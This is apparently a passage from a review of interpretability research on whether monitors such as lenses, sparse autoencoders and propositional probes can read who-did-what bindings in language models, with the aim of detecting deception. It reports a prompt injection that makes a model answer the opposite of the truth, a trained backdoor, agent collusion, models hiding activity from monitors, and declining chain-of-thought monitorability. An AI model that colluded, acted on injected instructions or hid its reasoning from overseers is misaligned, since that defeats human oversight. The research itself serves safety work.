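Dawlah and colleagues tested whether the lens's part of a vector contains roles at all. Their sentences come in families of four, which combine each role with each position. After each sentence, the model completes "Question: Who treated someone? Answer: The". The table shows one family, with the doctor as the target. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "doctor" to that of "lawyer", so it is positive when the model favours the doctor.

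| Doctor's role | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Treats | The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| Treats | The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| Receives treatment | The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| Receives treatment | The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

The sign is right every time, but the model gives the right answer a much lower probability when the lawyer does the treating. In the third sentence, where both word order and common sense point to the wrong person, it still gives "doctor" a probability of 27 per cent. Ferreira's listeners faced the same two misleading cues in "the dog was bitten by the man".

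In each family, the doctor comes first once in each role, so averaging over the family cancels out word order. The main experiment used three pairs of people (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four kinds of grammar, with 50 families for each combination. That makes 2,400 sentences for each of three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT.

Dawlah and colleagues split the vector at the end of each sentence into the lens's part (a combination of up to 16 lens directions) and the remainder. They trained linear probes to read the target's role from each part and, for comparison, from the vector's projection onto 16 random directions. Guessing would give 0.5.

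| Probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| Remainder | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| 16 random directions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| Lens's part | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The probe does slightly worse on the lens's part than on the random directions, but the gap is under two percentage points in both Gemma models. The comparison also isn't quite even, because the random directions are the same for every sentence, while the lens directions are the 16 that fit each sentence best. The large gap between the lens's part and the remainder matters more. Almost everything the probe needs is in the part of the vector that the lens discards.

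Probes that could multiply pairs of numbers, which tensor products might require, did no better on the part the lens captures. The lens picked up some grammar on Gemma-3-27B-IT, where its top words included "noun" and "Passive". But a list with "passive", "doctor" and "lawyer" doesn't show who treated whom.

### Trying to change the roles

A probe can't show what information the model uses, so Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles. For each person, they fitted a direction that should make the model treat that person as the doer, and pushed the vector both ways along it. A push counted as a change in binding only if it did more than make the model say "doctor" more often. In the table of four sentences, the score averages 8.56 when the doctor does the treating and −1.69 when the lawyer does, a gap of 10.25. A push that alters the model's record of roles should narrow this gap,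 whereas one that only biases the answer, such as by adding 1 to all four scores, leaves it unchanged.

The pushes biased the answers of the two Gemma models. In Gemma-3-12B, the score rose by 0.94 or fell by 0.99, depending on the direction of the push. But in all three models, the gap changed no more than it did in control experiments, such as pushing along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The strongest push on Gemma-3-27B-IT actually widened the gap by 0.18, compared with 0.22 when pushing along the absent person's direction.

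This is weak evidence that the lens's part is irrelevant to binding, because a check on the editing method failed. Swapping the lens components for "doctor" and "nurse" should have shifted the model's answer from one to the other. Dawlah and colleagues required a shift of at least five percentage points but got less than half a point in every model. Gurnee and colleagues got much better results from swaps on Claude, but they edited every token, while Dawlah and colleagues edited one token at one layer and accept that their edits may have been too weak.

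Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions, then repeated the questions about roles and asked a control question about which person matched a professional description. At the person's own token in Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on roles fell from 99 to 74 per cent, while accuracy on the control question stayed at 92 per cent. Removing ten random directions barely affected binding, and the result was similar for three versions of the lens.

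In Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy on roles fell only from 79 to 77 per cent. In Gemma-3-12B, it fell from 88 to 74 per cent at the person's own token, but accuracy on the control question fell too, so the test couldn't isolate binding. Dawlah and colleagues count this as no specific damage, which leaves one model of three with a clear effect. They can't say whether that model's size or its training to follow instructions explains why it differed from the other two.

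The result for Gemma-3-27B-IT means that the lens's part may contain something the model needs to assign roles, even if the model stores the roles themselves elsewhere.

### Probes that fail on new people

The probes were highly accurate at the end of the sentence only when tested on pairs of people that were in the training data. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy at that position dropped to 28 per cent for the whole vector and 32 per cent for the lens's part, both well below chance.

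Dawlah and colleagues blame the probing setup, since every part of the vector failed in the same way. They may be right, but in that case the table shows only that the vector for "the doctor treated the nurse" differs consistently from the vector for "the nurse treated the doctor". It doesn't show that the vector has a general mark for the doer, which a monitor would need in order to interpret sentences about other people.

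The probes transferred slightly better at the person's own token, where they were right 59 to 64 per cent of the time with the whole vector and 51 to 52 per cent with the lens's part. In Qwen3.6-27B, they were right 71 per cent of the time with 16 random directions from the vector, more than with the whole vector. Those directions can't contain more information than the whole vector, so part of the difference must come from how well the probes learn.

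Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found something else the lens misses. They gave models suggested answers, some of them wrong, as a faulty calculator might. In logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a wrong answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 per cent of the time. In a Llama model, none of the internal state that determined whether the model used a suggestion was in the part the lens reads, and a Qwen model showed the same separation. This is another case where the words a model is poised to say don't reveal what controls its answer, although it isn't a binding problem.

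### What sparse autoencoders miss

Sparse autoencoders, which break a vector into features, can also produce lists of concepts. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tests whether those features include bindings. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on facts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London" until it answered every question correctly, then worked out how it did so.

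The first layer writes an address for each fact, roughly the sum of a vector for the person and a vector for the relation, and stores the answer separately. The second layer matches the question to the right address and fetches the answer. A linear probe could identify the address every time, and the sum explained 99.8 per cent of the variation in the addresses. Changing the address made the model give a wrong answer from another fact, so the model uses the address.

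Sparse autoencoders trained on the same vectors had no clean features for whole addresses, such as "where Alice lives". Yet the model still answered perfectly when the researchers replaced its vectors with the autoencoders' reconstructions. People often judge autoencoders by this test, but here it would not reveal the problem. Even an autoencoder that found both parts of the address would list "Alice" and "lives in" as separate entries, without showing that they belong together.

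Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) had warned of such problems two years earlier, in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. They argued that if a network combines concepts in a way that preserves their roles, instead of just adding them, a dictionary of features could mislead in two ways.

One is that the same concept might appear several times. Suppose that a network stores the pair *x* and *y* as

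*x* + *Ay*

where the matrix *A* marks the second place. A dictionary will then contain one feature for "toxic" in first place and another, which Wattenberg and Viégas call an echo, for "toxic" in second place. Someone who switches off one of them might leave the other active.

The dictionary might also miss features. If the network binds concepts by multiplying their vectors, 10,000 concepts could form 100 million pairs, and most would be too rare for an autoencoder to learn. It might learn "inspiring" and "architecture" but never "inspiring architecture". Binding tags could be even harder to find, because a tag may mean only that two items belong together. Dai and colleagues later found that tags largely encode order, so an autoencoder might learn a feature for "second", but that feature alone would not show which item is second.

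Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural. The two-layer transformer gives some support to their warning about missing features, though it is far simpler than a language model. Wattenberg and Viégas also warn that the best direction for predicting what a model does may not be the best one for changing it, which is another reason not to conclude much from Dawlah and colleagues' unsuccessful pushes.

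### A vocabulary with roles

It would be easy to conclude from all this that linear tools can't read bindings. But Zhang and McCoy showed that if bindings are tensor products, a linear probe for a given role is an unbinding step. The earlier example with perpendicular roles makes the difference clear:

"cat chases dog" = [1 0; 0 1]

"dog chases cat" = [0 1; 1 0]

The top row is for the cat and the bottom row for the dog. The left column is for the chaser and the right column for the one chased. Here are four ways to read these matrices:

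| Entry in the list | How to calculate it | "cat chases dog" | "dog chases cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | add up the top row | 1 | 1 |
| dog | add up the bottom row | 1 | 1 |
| cat as chaser | take the top left number | 1 | 0 |
| dog as chaser | take the bottom left number | 0 | 1 |

All four readings are linear, but only the entries with roles distinguish the two sentences. On this view, the problem is that the vocabulary lists concepts without roles, not that the readings are linear.

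The lens's entries might lack roles because the lens averages across texts. If the model is about to name the chaser in half the texts and the one chased in the other half, the average direction for "cat" weights the two numbers in the top row equally. The cat's role depends on the difference between those numbers, which the average direction doesn't measure. This is only an illustration, but it fits Dawlah and colleagues' finding that linear probes can read roles well from the part of the vector that the lens discards.

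Sparse autoencoders can also learn features that represent a word in a particular role, at least for simple sentences. Zhang and McCoy tested whether a feature was more active when a word had a certain role, such as "actor" as the subject, than when it did not. Autoencoders given no information about roles scored between 73 and 98 per cent across six models, where chance was 50 per cent. Those trained with the correct labels scored at least 97 per cent, and those built directly from tensor products scored at least 95 per cent.

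However, these sentences had only 159 combinations of word and role, and McCoy and colleagues doubt that a language model stores every combination in a language separately. A monitor could also avoid storing them all. With ten thousand words and a hundred roles, it could store one vector per word and one per role, 10,100 in total, and multiply them in pairs when needed, instead of storing a million combinations.

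The reply works only if someone gives the monitor the right roles. To detect deception, it needs roles such as deceiver and deceived rather than subject and object, because the user is the subject of "the user was deceived by the model". These roles must also work for people and situations that weren't in the monitor's training data. Dawlah and colleagues' probes failed a much easier version of this test, when the people changed from doctors and nurses to drivers and passengers.

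### What this means for a deception alarm

An alarm that goes off when the lens lists words like "deceive" could still help by warning that deception may be involved, and someone who reads the transcript can often work out who is deceiving whom. Nanda, whose team reproduced the main results on Qwen3.6-27B, expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses but suspects it would raise many false alarms if used to watch for hidden deception.

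*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) reports words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in 86 per cent of AI agents that were about to collude, but also in 33 per cent of the same agents given honest instructions. At those rates, if one agent in ten were colluding, more than three quarters of the agents flagged by these words would be honest. Some honest agents may produce such words because they noticed something suspicious in what another agent wrote.

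The point in the transcript where the lens shows "deceive" doesn't settle whose deception the word refers to. Once a model has been trained as an assistant, its reactions appear in the lens while it is still reading the user's message. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, Gurnee and colleagues found "unsafe" and "WARNING" on the lens's list before the sentence ended. If "deceive" appears while the model is reading a user's message, it could therefore mean that the model suspects the user or that it is considering deceiving the user. Gurnee and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the same internal directions represented an emotion whether it belonged to the user, a fictional character or the model.

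A word can even appear in the lens through association alone. When a model read lists of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared after it had read only the first few.

These limits matter most where a model has to deal with dishonest people. A model that checks emails for scams would often set off the alarm during normal work. If its operators ignored the alarm whenever an email looked suspicious, they would also miss a case where the model was misleading them about that email. The absence of an alarm isn't reassuring either, because Gurnee and colleagues warn that well-practised misbehaviour might not show up in the lens.

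Dawlah and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to realistic monitoring. Their sentences were about treating and teaching, and none involved a model with plans of its own. A direct test would use pairs of transcripts with nearly the same words, where the model deceives the user in one and the user deceives the model in the other. If the monitor flagged both equally often, its operators would need other evidence to decide whether to stop the model or the user.

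## Can a monitor read the bindings themselves?

A monitor would have to output statements instead of lists of concepts to distinguish a model that plans to deceive a user from a user who plans to deceive a model. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls the aim of producing such statements propositional interpretability. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as the claim that Greg lives in Italy.

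Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Identifying the full statement still wouldn't show whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is merely supposing it for the sake of argument. A model that represents the outbreak of a war could be processing a news report or pursuing war as a goal. Chalmers uses words like "belief" and "goal" loosely enough that even a thermostat has a goal, so engineers don't need to settle whether AI systems have minds.

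His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move wins, then the goal of making that move. He expects this to take decades.

Researchers had already read simple statements from models' internal states. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) did this in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* with texts about beakers of coloured liquid. To find a beaker's final contents, their probe read the tokens that had described that beaker at the start, so the researchers had to specify which tokens to read. Chalmers also objects that standard probes need separate training for each statement, so they can't find one that nobody anticipated.

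### Building statements from parts

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, avoid training a probe for every statement. Their texts describe two people, each with a name, a country, an occupation and a favourite food. With 60 names and 71 other items, 4,260 statements are possible. The method needs only one vector for each of the 131 items, plus a general test of whether two items belong together. It works as follows:

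1. A probe for names compares each token's vector with a stored direction for every name. It reports the best match, or nothing if no match is strong enough.
2. Similar probes look for countries, foods and occupations.
3. For each country, food or occupation, the method calculates a binding score with every name it has found and picks the name with the highest score.
4. It outputs a statement such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

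The binding score relies on the tags that Feng and Steinhardt had found earlier. To calculate it, the researchers had to work out which directions in a vector hold the tags. Suppose that Greg lives in Peru and Laura lives in Italy. They first erased the pairing by moving both names' tags to their midpoint and doing the same for the countries, which left the model guessing between Peru and Italy. They then pushed Greg's vector by *x* and Laura's by −*x*, and Peru's by *y* and Italy's by −*y*. If only one direction mattered, the probability of a right answer after small pushes would be roughly

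*F*(*x*, *y*) = 0.5 + *cxy*

Pushing only the names changes nothing, because the countries still have identical tags. If *c* is positive, Greg goes with Peru again when *x* and *y* have the same sign, and with Italy when they have opposite signs. The number *c* is the mixed second derivative of *F*, which measures how much the effect of one push depends on the other. The model's actual vectors contain 5,120 numbers each, so *c* becomes a matrix. Feng and colleagues kept its 50 strongest directions. The binding score multiplies two items' components along these directions and adds up the products, giving more weight to the stronger directions.

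When the researchers swapped two names' components along the 50 directions, the model swapped their countries too. This worked even for a third person, although the researchers had calculated the directions from texts with only two. With 50 random directions instead, the probes never produced a completely correct list.

### When the model's answers are wrong

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on Tulu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, using only sentences from a fixed English template. They then tested the probes on short stories and Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model itself about each person.

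The table below gives the share of texts with all six statements right and the average overlap between the output and the true list. The overlap is the number of statements that appear in both lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. If a probe finds five of the six true statements and adds a false one, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Probes: all right | Probes: overlap | Model's answers: all right | Model's answers: overlap |
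|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 97% | 0.99 | 100% | 1.00 |
| English story | 55% | 0.90 | 93% | 0.98 |
| Spanish story | 26% | 0.78 | 40% | 0.78 |
| Template, with prompt injection | 98% | 0.99 | 7% | 0.49 |
| English story, with prompt injection | 55% | 0.90 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Spanish story, with prompt injection | 24% | 0.76 | 6% | 0.51 |
| Spanish story, with backdoor | 9% | 0.68 | 0% | 0.00 |

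In the first three rows, asking the model works at least as well as probing it. Some of the probes' errors in Spanish came from failing to find the items rather than from binding them wrongly, since the food probe found the right foods in only 58 per cent of the texts.

The probes become useful when something interferes with the model's answers. One example is a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in text the model has to process. When the injection was "Always answer the opposite," the model's answers became mostly wrong, but the probes' output hardly changed. So an instruction can change what a model answers without disturbing its record of who lives where. This isn't a case of deception, since the model was arguably just obeying its prompt.

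Feng and colleagues trained a backdoor into Tulu, a hidden behaviour that made it give wrong answers to questions about Spanish texts. The probes did much better than the model's answers, but the share of their lists that were completely correct fell from 26 to 9 per cent. The extra training must have either damaged the record or made it harder to read.

The third test used texts that contradicted gender stereotypes, for example by stating that a nurse was male and a chief executive was female. The researchers compared the model's answers with the binding scores between each occupation and the words "male" and "female". Both leaned towards the stereotype, but the binding scores leaned much less. Some of the bias therefore seems to arise when the model binds occupations to genders, and some when it answers.

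A monitor that reads bindings would repeat the second kind of error. The result also provides some evidence that a familiar pairing can compete with the right one inside a language model. The stories about invented objects didn't test this. But the 50 directions may contain more than bindings, so an ordinary association between "nurse" and "female" could have affected the score.

### What the probes cannot read

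The binding score also depends partly on word order. In one test, the text introduced two friends, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right 44 per cent of the time. Choosing a person at random for each country would give 25 per cent, and matching people to countries in order would give zero. In most of the errors, the probes assigned both countries to the same person, and accuracy rose to 76 per cent when the researchers allowed each person only one country. With three people, the score didn't clearly separate the second from the third.

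For oversight, it matters more that the probes never read the relation. They output LivesIn because Italy is a country, so they would presumably give the same output for a text in which Greg hates Italy. Inferring the relation from the type of entity would fail with "deceive", because either the model or the user could fill either role. The grid of people and relations that Dai and colleagues found suggests models mark the relation, and a probe that read both coordinates might solve this problem.

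Chalmers finds the probes suggestive but far from open-ended. He also has three broader doubts about probing, one of which is that training a probe requires known answers. Researchers know who lives where in a text they wrote, but they rarely know whether a model is planning to deceive someone. Feng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by training on simple texts and testing on harder ones, but they still need some examples with known answers.

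Probes also cover only a few kinds of statement. They can detect something like a belief about the text, but it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals or probabilities. Chalmers suggests that combining binding probes with sparse autoencoders might widen the vocabulary, but this alone would not distinguish a belief from a goal.

He also objects that probes detect information without showing that the model uses it. The swapping experiments show that the model uses the binding directions in simple texts, but not that it acts on every statement the probes output.

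Whether a model uses the information a probe detects matters less for raising an alarm than for explaining the model's behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers then test by intervention. But it also describes a 2024 experiment in which a simple probe almost perfectly detected when a hidden trigger had switched on a model's bad behaviour. It warns that such monitors can stop working without any visible sign when the inputs change, and that a model might learn to hide activity from a monitor.

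### The right binding behind a wrong answer

Comparing probes with answers can also reveal ordinary mistakes. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested whether models still have the right binding when they give a wrong answer. Each text paired eight nouns with eight obligations, in the form "pilot: paint". A question about one noun's obligation followed after 64 random tokens. They used 16 models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, and trained a probe to read the right obligation from the vector at the end of the question.

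When the models answered wrongly, the probe identified the right obligation about 32 per cent of the time, 19.6 percentage points above the 12.5 per cent expected from picking one of the eight obligations at random. This average covers 14 models and leaves out two that made too few errors. The probe did best on OPT-1.3B, where it recovered the right obligation for 65 per cent of the wrong answers.

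A probe might score well by favouring one position in the list, such as the last obligation. To rule this out, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. The probe's output changed with the question and was right far more often than the baseline in most models.

These mistakes resemble the swap errors in monkeys that remembered both colours but selected the wrong one. But the probe also failed on about two thirds of the wrong answers, and in those cases the model may have lost the binding or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. On an easier version with four pairs and no random tokens, the probe recovered between 47 and 80 per cent, against a baseline of 25 per cent.

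### Disagreement as a warning

If the probe often has the right binding when the model's answer is wrong, disagreement between the two should be a warning sign. Ravulapalli and colleagues gave each answer a score equal to the probe's confidence if the two agreed, and minus that confidence if they disagreed. An answer that matches a 90 per cent confident probe scores 0.9, and one that contradicts it scores −0.9.

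They judged the score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

The disagreement score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between the model's two most likely answers. Out of 100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the disagreement score would rank about eight more correctly. The probe's confidence alone was no better than the model's, because a probe can be very confident when the model is wrong.

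A simpler measure did nearly as well. Predictive entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

*H* = −Σ<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

Entropy, *H*, is 0 if one answer gets all the probability and highest when every answer is equally likely. The disagreement score beat entropy by only 0.025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.078, so there may be no real advantage. Entropy also doesn't require a probe, training examples or access to the model's internal vectors. An operator who only wants to know which answers to check therefore has little reason to use the probe, but the probe also suggests what the right answer is.

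### Steering towards the probe's reading

Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to correct the model. Suppose that the model is about to answer "paint", but the probe reads "deliver". They change the vector *h* at the end of the question to

*h* + 0.5 |*h*| *u*

where |*h*| is the length of *h*, and *u* is a vector of length 1 that points from the average vector for "paint" to the average vector for "deliver". If the model and the probe agree, they change nothing. The method doesn't need to know the right answer to the question, although training the probe did require questions with known answers.

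They tested this on eight models with six pairs and a longer distraction. Accuracy rose in every model, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32 to 75 per cent, while Qwen2.5-14B, which was already right 89 per cent of the time, gained less than one point. Pushes of the same size in random directions corrected far fewer errors.

The steering also made between 3 and 36 per cent of the originally correct answers wrong. The losses were worst for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which originally got 32 out of 100 questions right. Steering made about 12 of those answers wrong and corrected about 21 of the other 68, so the total rose to about 42. An overall gain can therefore hide many new errors, which would matter if some of the original answers were more important than others.

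It isn't clear that the steering repairs the model's own way of looking up a binding. The probe may identify bindings more accurately than the rest of the model does, in which case steering replaces the model's answer with the probe's. In the task with eight pairs, Pythia-1.4B answered correctly 26 per cent of the time, but the probe gave the right obligation 71 per cent of the time when the researchers asked about each noun in turn. It would be useful to compare steering with using the probe's answer directly. Ravulapalli and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't worked out how the change in the vector leads to a different answer.

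They also tried writing the probe's reading into the prompt before the question. This raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points across six models, but lowered it by about five points in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, which had already been right 94 per cent of the time. The advantage of this version is that a person can see the correction in the text.

### Where repair failed

Steering has failed on other tasks. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to correct hallucinations, false answers that a model makes up. They asked seven models trivia questions and trained probes to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Steering along the direction that separated the two didn't correct a single answer in any model, at any of the six strengths they tried. In the five larger models, the model's confidence also detected wrong answers better than the probe did, though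 a probe can raise a warning before the model writes anything.

This result plausibly differs from the binding result because the model may never have learned the answer to a trivia question, and a general direction from "wrong" to "right" doesn't indicate which answer is right. In the binding task, the answer was in the prompt, and the researchers chose a new direction for each question. But Roy and colleagues changed only one token at one layer, so their result doesn't show that other kinds of steering would fail.

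In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could recognise hazards, such as an emergency or a harmful drug interaction, in 400 descriptions of patients. Of the 144 descriptions that involved a hazard, Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65. A probe on its internal vectors separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, but the best steering method corrected only 19 of the 79 missed hazards and made the model miss 4 that it had recognised before. Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder changed no outcomes.

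Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has nearly all the knowledge it needs but doesn't act on it. The gap between its knowledge and its actions may be smaller than it looks, because the probe may have relied partly on the style of the text. A doctor invented 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patients' messages. A probe that could only tell invented cases from real messages would already detect hazards with an AUROC of 0.83. If some of the probe's success did come from style, steering would have less medical knowledge to work with.

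### Bindings that change

Ravulapalli and colleagues' positive result comes from one artificial task with single-token answers, and from models much smaller than the leading ones. Errors were more often recoverable in models that did better on the task, but the two best models made too few errors to be included. Extending this trend to the leading models would be risky.

The method also works poorly when bindings change. The probe for Pythia-1.4B did little better than the baseline on wrong answers when a later instruction replaced an obligation, or when an obligation applied only within a marked part of the text. Telling the model that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help.

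This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that models gather the relevant changes when asked a question instead of keeping an updated record of everything. They also found no consistent record of all the boxes when they probed the last token's vector in Llama 3.1 70B. If a model never stores the current state in one place, a probe can't read it there, and a monitor would have to combine the original bindings with the later changes itself. An AI agent that edits files or handles orders constantly changes such facts. Ravulapalli and colleagues propose testing their method next on an agent that reads a name in a program correctly but then makes the wrong edit.

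## Do written reasoning and AI reviewers keep track of who did what?

Probes work poorly when bindings keep changing, but a model can write each change down. Many models now reason in writing before they answer, and overseers can read this text, called a chain of thought. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a typical setup in which one leading AI agent monitors another by reading its actions and reasoning. Misbinding could therefore happen when the monitored model writes about who did what, and again when the monitor reads it.

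### What writing "x = 7" does

Suppose x = 7, y = x + 5 and z = 2y, and we ask a model for z. To answer immediately, the model has to work out y in one layer and use it in a later one, because each layer can only use the results of earlier layers. If the chain of steps is long enough, the model runs out of layers.

If the model writes "y = 12" first, the 12 becomes a token that later positions can attend to from the first layer, so all the model's layers are available for computing z. A person can also check the 12. But earlier values stay in the text, so if x changes several times, the model still has to find the latest one.

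In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) trained a small Qwen model to multiply long numbers and to find the path with the largest total through a grid of numbers, answering either directly or with written steps. When it answered directly, the model began to struggle at three-digit by three-digit multiplication and failed completely on larger numbers. With written steps, it was almost always right. It still did well when the researchers deleted the words from the steps and left only numbers and symbols, so the stored values seem to matter more than the explanation around them.

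The researchers also changed values while the model was working. In 8493 × 7, the first carry is 2, because 3 × 7 = 21. When they changed the carry to 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451. The altered carry leads to exactly that answer, so the model was using the written number.

Changing a value in a multiplication didn't always change the answer as expected. The most common reason was that the model took a shortcut. While it was multiplying 7967 by 1000, for example, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit, but the model then used neither and copied 7967. A correct line in a model's reasoning therefore doesn't prove that the model relied on it. Changing the line and checking whether the answer changes is a better test.

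In another experiment, they replaced the digits of each intermediate result with a single vector, which a person could not read as text. Accuracy on multiplication hardly changed, except on one size of grid, where it fell by 9 per cent. This result is less encouraging for oversight, because the model apparently needs to store its intermediate values but can do so in a form people cannot read.

These were arithmetic problems, and there is less evidence on keeping track of people and objects. In the closest comparison, by Haputhanthri and colleagues, a model could count objects in crowded pictures after it had learned to write down each object's coordinates. Tang and colleagues suggest why writing might help with their boxes. They found that the model also marks a removal at the box's number. This mark does record which box lost the object, but it gets weaker with every further operation. Written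 steps would shorten the stretch of text over which the mark has to last.

That can't be the whole explanation, because erasing the mark at the box's number did not bring the removed object back into the model's answers. It may explain additions better, since the mark does affect the answer there. For removals, a simpler possibility is that the model can look up the contents directly from a line such as "Box 3 now contains a pill". Tang and colleagues didn't test either idea by comparing answers with and without written steps.

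### Less reasoning on the page

In July 2025, researchers from several AI companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning gave overseers a rare chance to spot an intent to misbehave, but warned that the chance might not last. A later study, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

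AISI has tested how well models solve problems without written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models tested before it, the limit was problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes. In the technical report on this work, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

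OpenAI has reached a similar conclusion about its own models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines possible causes of such changes. Models that start out better at predicting text are also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in architecture improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

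None of these studies measured bindings, so applying their results to bindings is inference. Suppose a model summarising a long email exchange has to work out that "the supplier" in the ninth message is the firm that complained in the second. If it writes this down, a reader can check it against the two messages. But if it silently picks the wrong firm, the summary will blame that firm and nothing on the page will show where the mistake came from.

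A model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of mathematics in its internal vectors must be keeping many values apart there, so it may well bind values more reliably than older models do. Its mistakes would then be rarer but harder to trace. An overseer could ask for a list of who did what, but the model might reread the emails to produce it, so the list could be correct even if the summary was wrong.

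### Which agent made the mistake?

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on one task, and when the task fails, someone has to find out which agent was at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do this, using 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm had assembled most of these systems from GPT-4o agents. The agents' task was to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web or reading files. The reviewing model had to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step where it went wrong.

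Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of reading the log:

- all of it at once
- one step at a time, stopping at the first mistake
- by halves, with the model choosing which half contains the mistake, then which half of that, until one step is left

The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These figures average the results from two conditions, one where the reviewer had the correct answer to the agents' question and one where it didn't.

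Only one agent acts at each step, so identifying the correct step also identifies the agent. This means that for every 53 times the reviewer named the right agent, it also named the right step at most about 14 times. In most of the other cases, it pointed to the wrong action.

It would be a mistake to read these numbers as a rate of misbinding, because the task requires a judgement about causes. Let τ be the original run and *Z*(τ) be 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Let τ′ be the run as it would have gone if agent *i* had acted correctly at step *t*. The error is decisive if

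*Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ′) = 0

and if several errors meet this condition, the earliest one counts. For example, suppose one agent looks up a flight for the wrong date, a second agent is supposed to check the date but doesn't, and a third reports the price. Correcting either of the first two would have saved the task, so the official answer is the agent that looked up the flight. A reviewer that blamed the checker would be marked wrong, even if it knew exactly what each agent had done.

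People find this hard too. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes each, and were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels before they discussed them. The reviewing models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are now far behind the leading models, so the results are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

A test of binding alone would require the reviewer to identify who ran or approved a certain command, but not who was to blame. Agents' logs often contain the conditions that make models misbind, such as many similar items and frequent changes. Rare mistakes also add up over a long log, as they do over a long proof, so a high score on short transcripts is weak evidence of accuracy on long ones.

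Some of this work doesn't need a language model. The software that runs the agents tracks which one is active at each step, so it can label every action with that agent's name. A reviewer that has found the suspicious step can look up who took it. The software helps less with what the agents write about each other. If one agent writes "I deleted the file you approved", the reviewer still has to work out which file that was and whether the other agent approved it.

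### Whose words are these?

A model also has to keep track of where its information came from. Its input may include the user's requests, documents, the output of other programs and its own earlier answers. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, borrow a term from research on human memory, where reality monitoring means distinguishing what a person perceived from what they imagined. They warn that a model that can't tell its own output from the user's words will treat its own mistakes as facts the user supplied.

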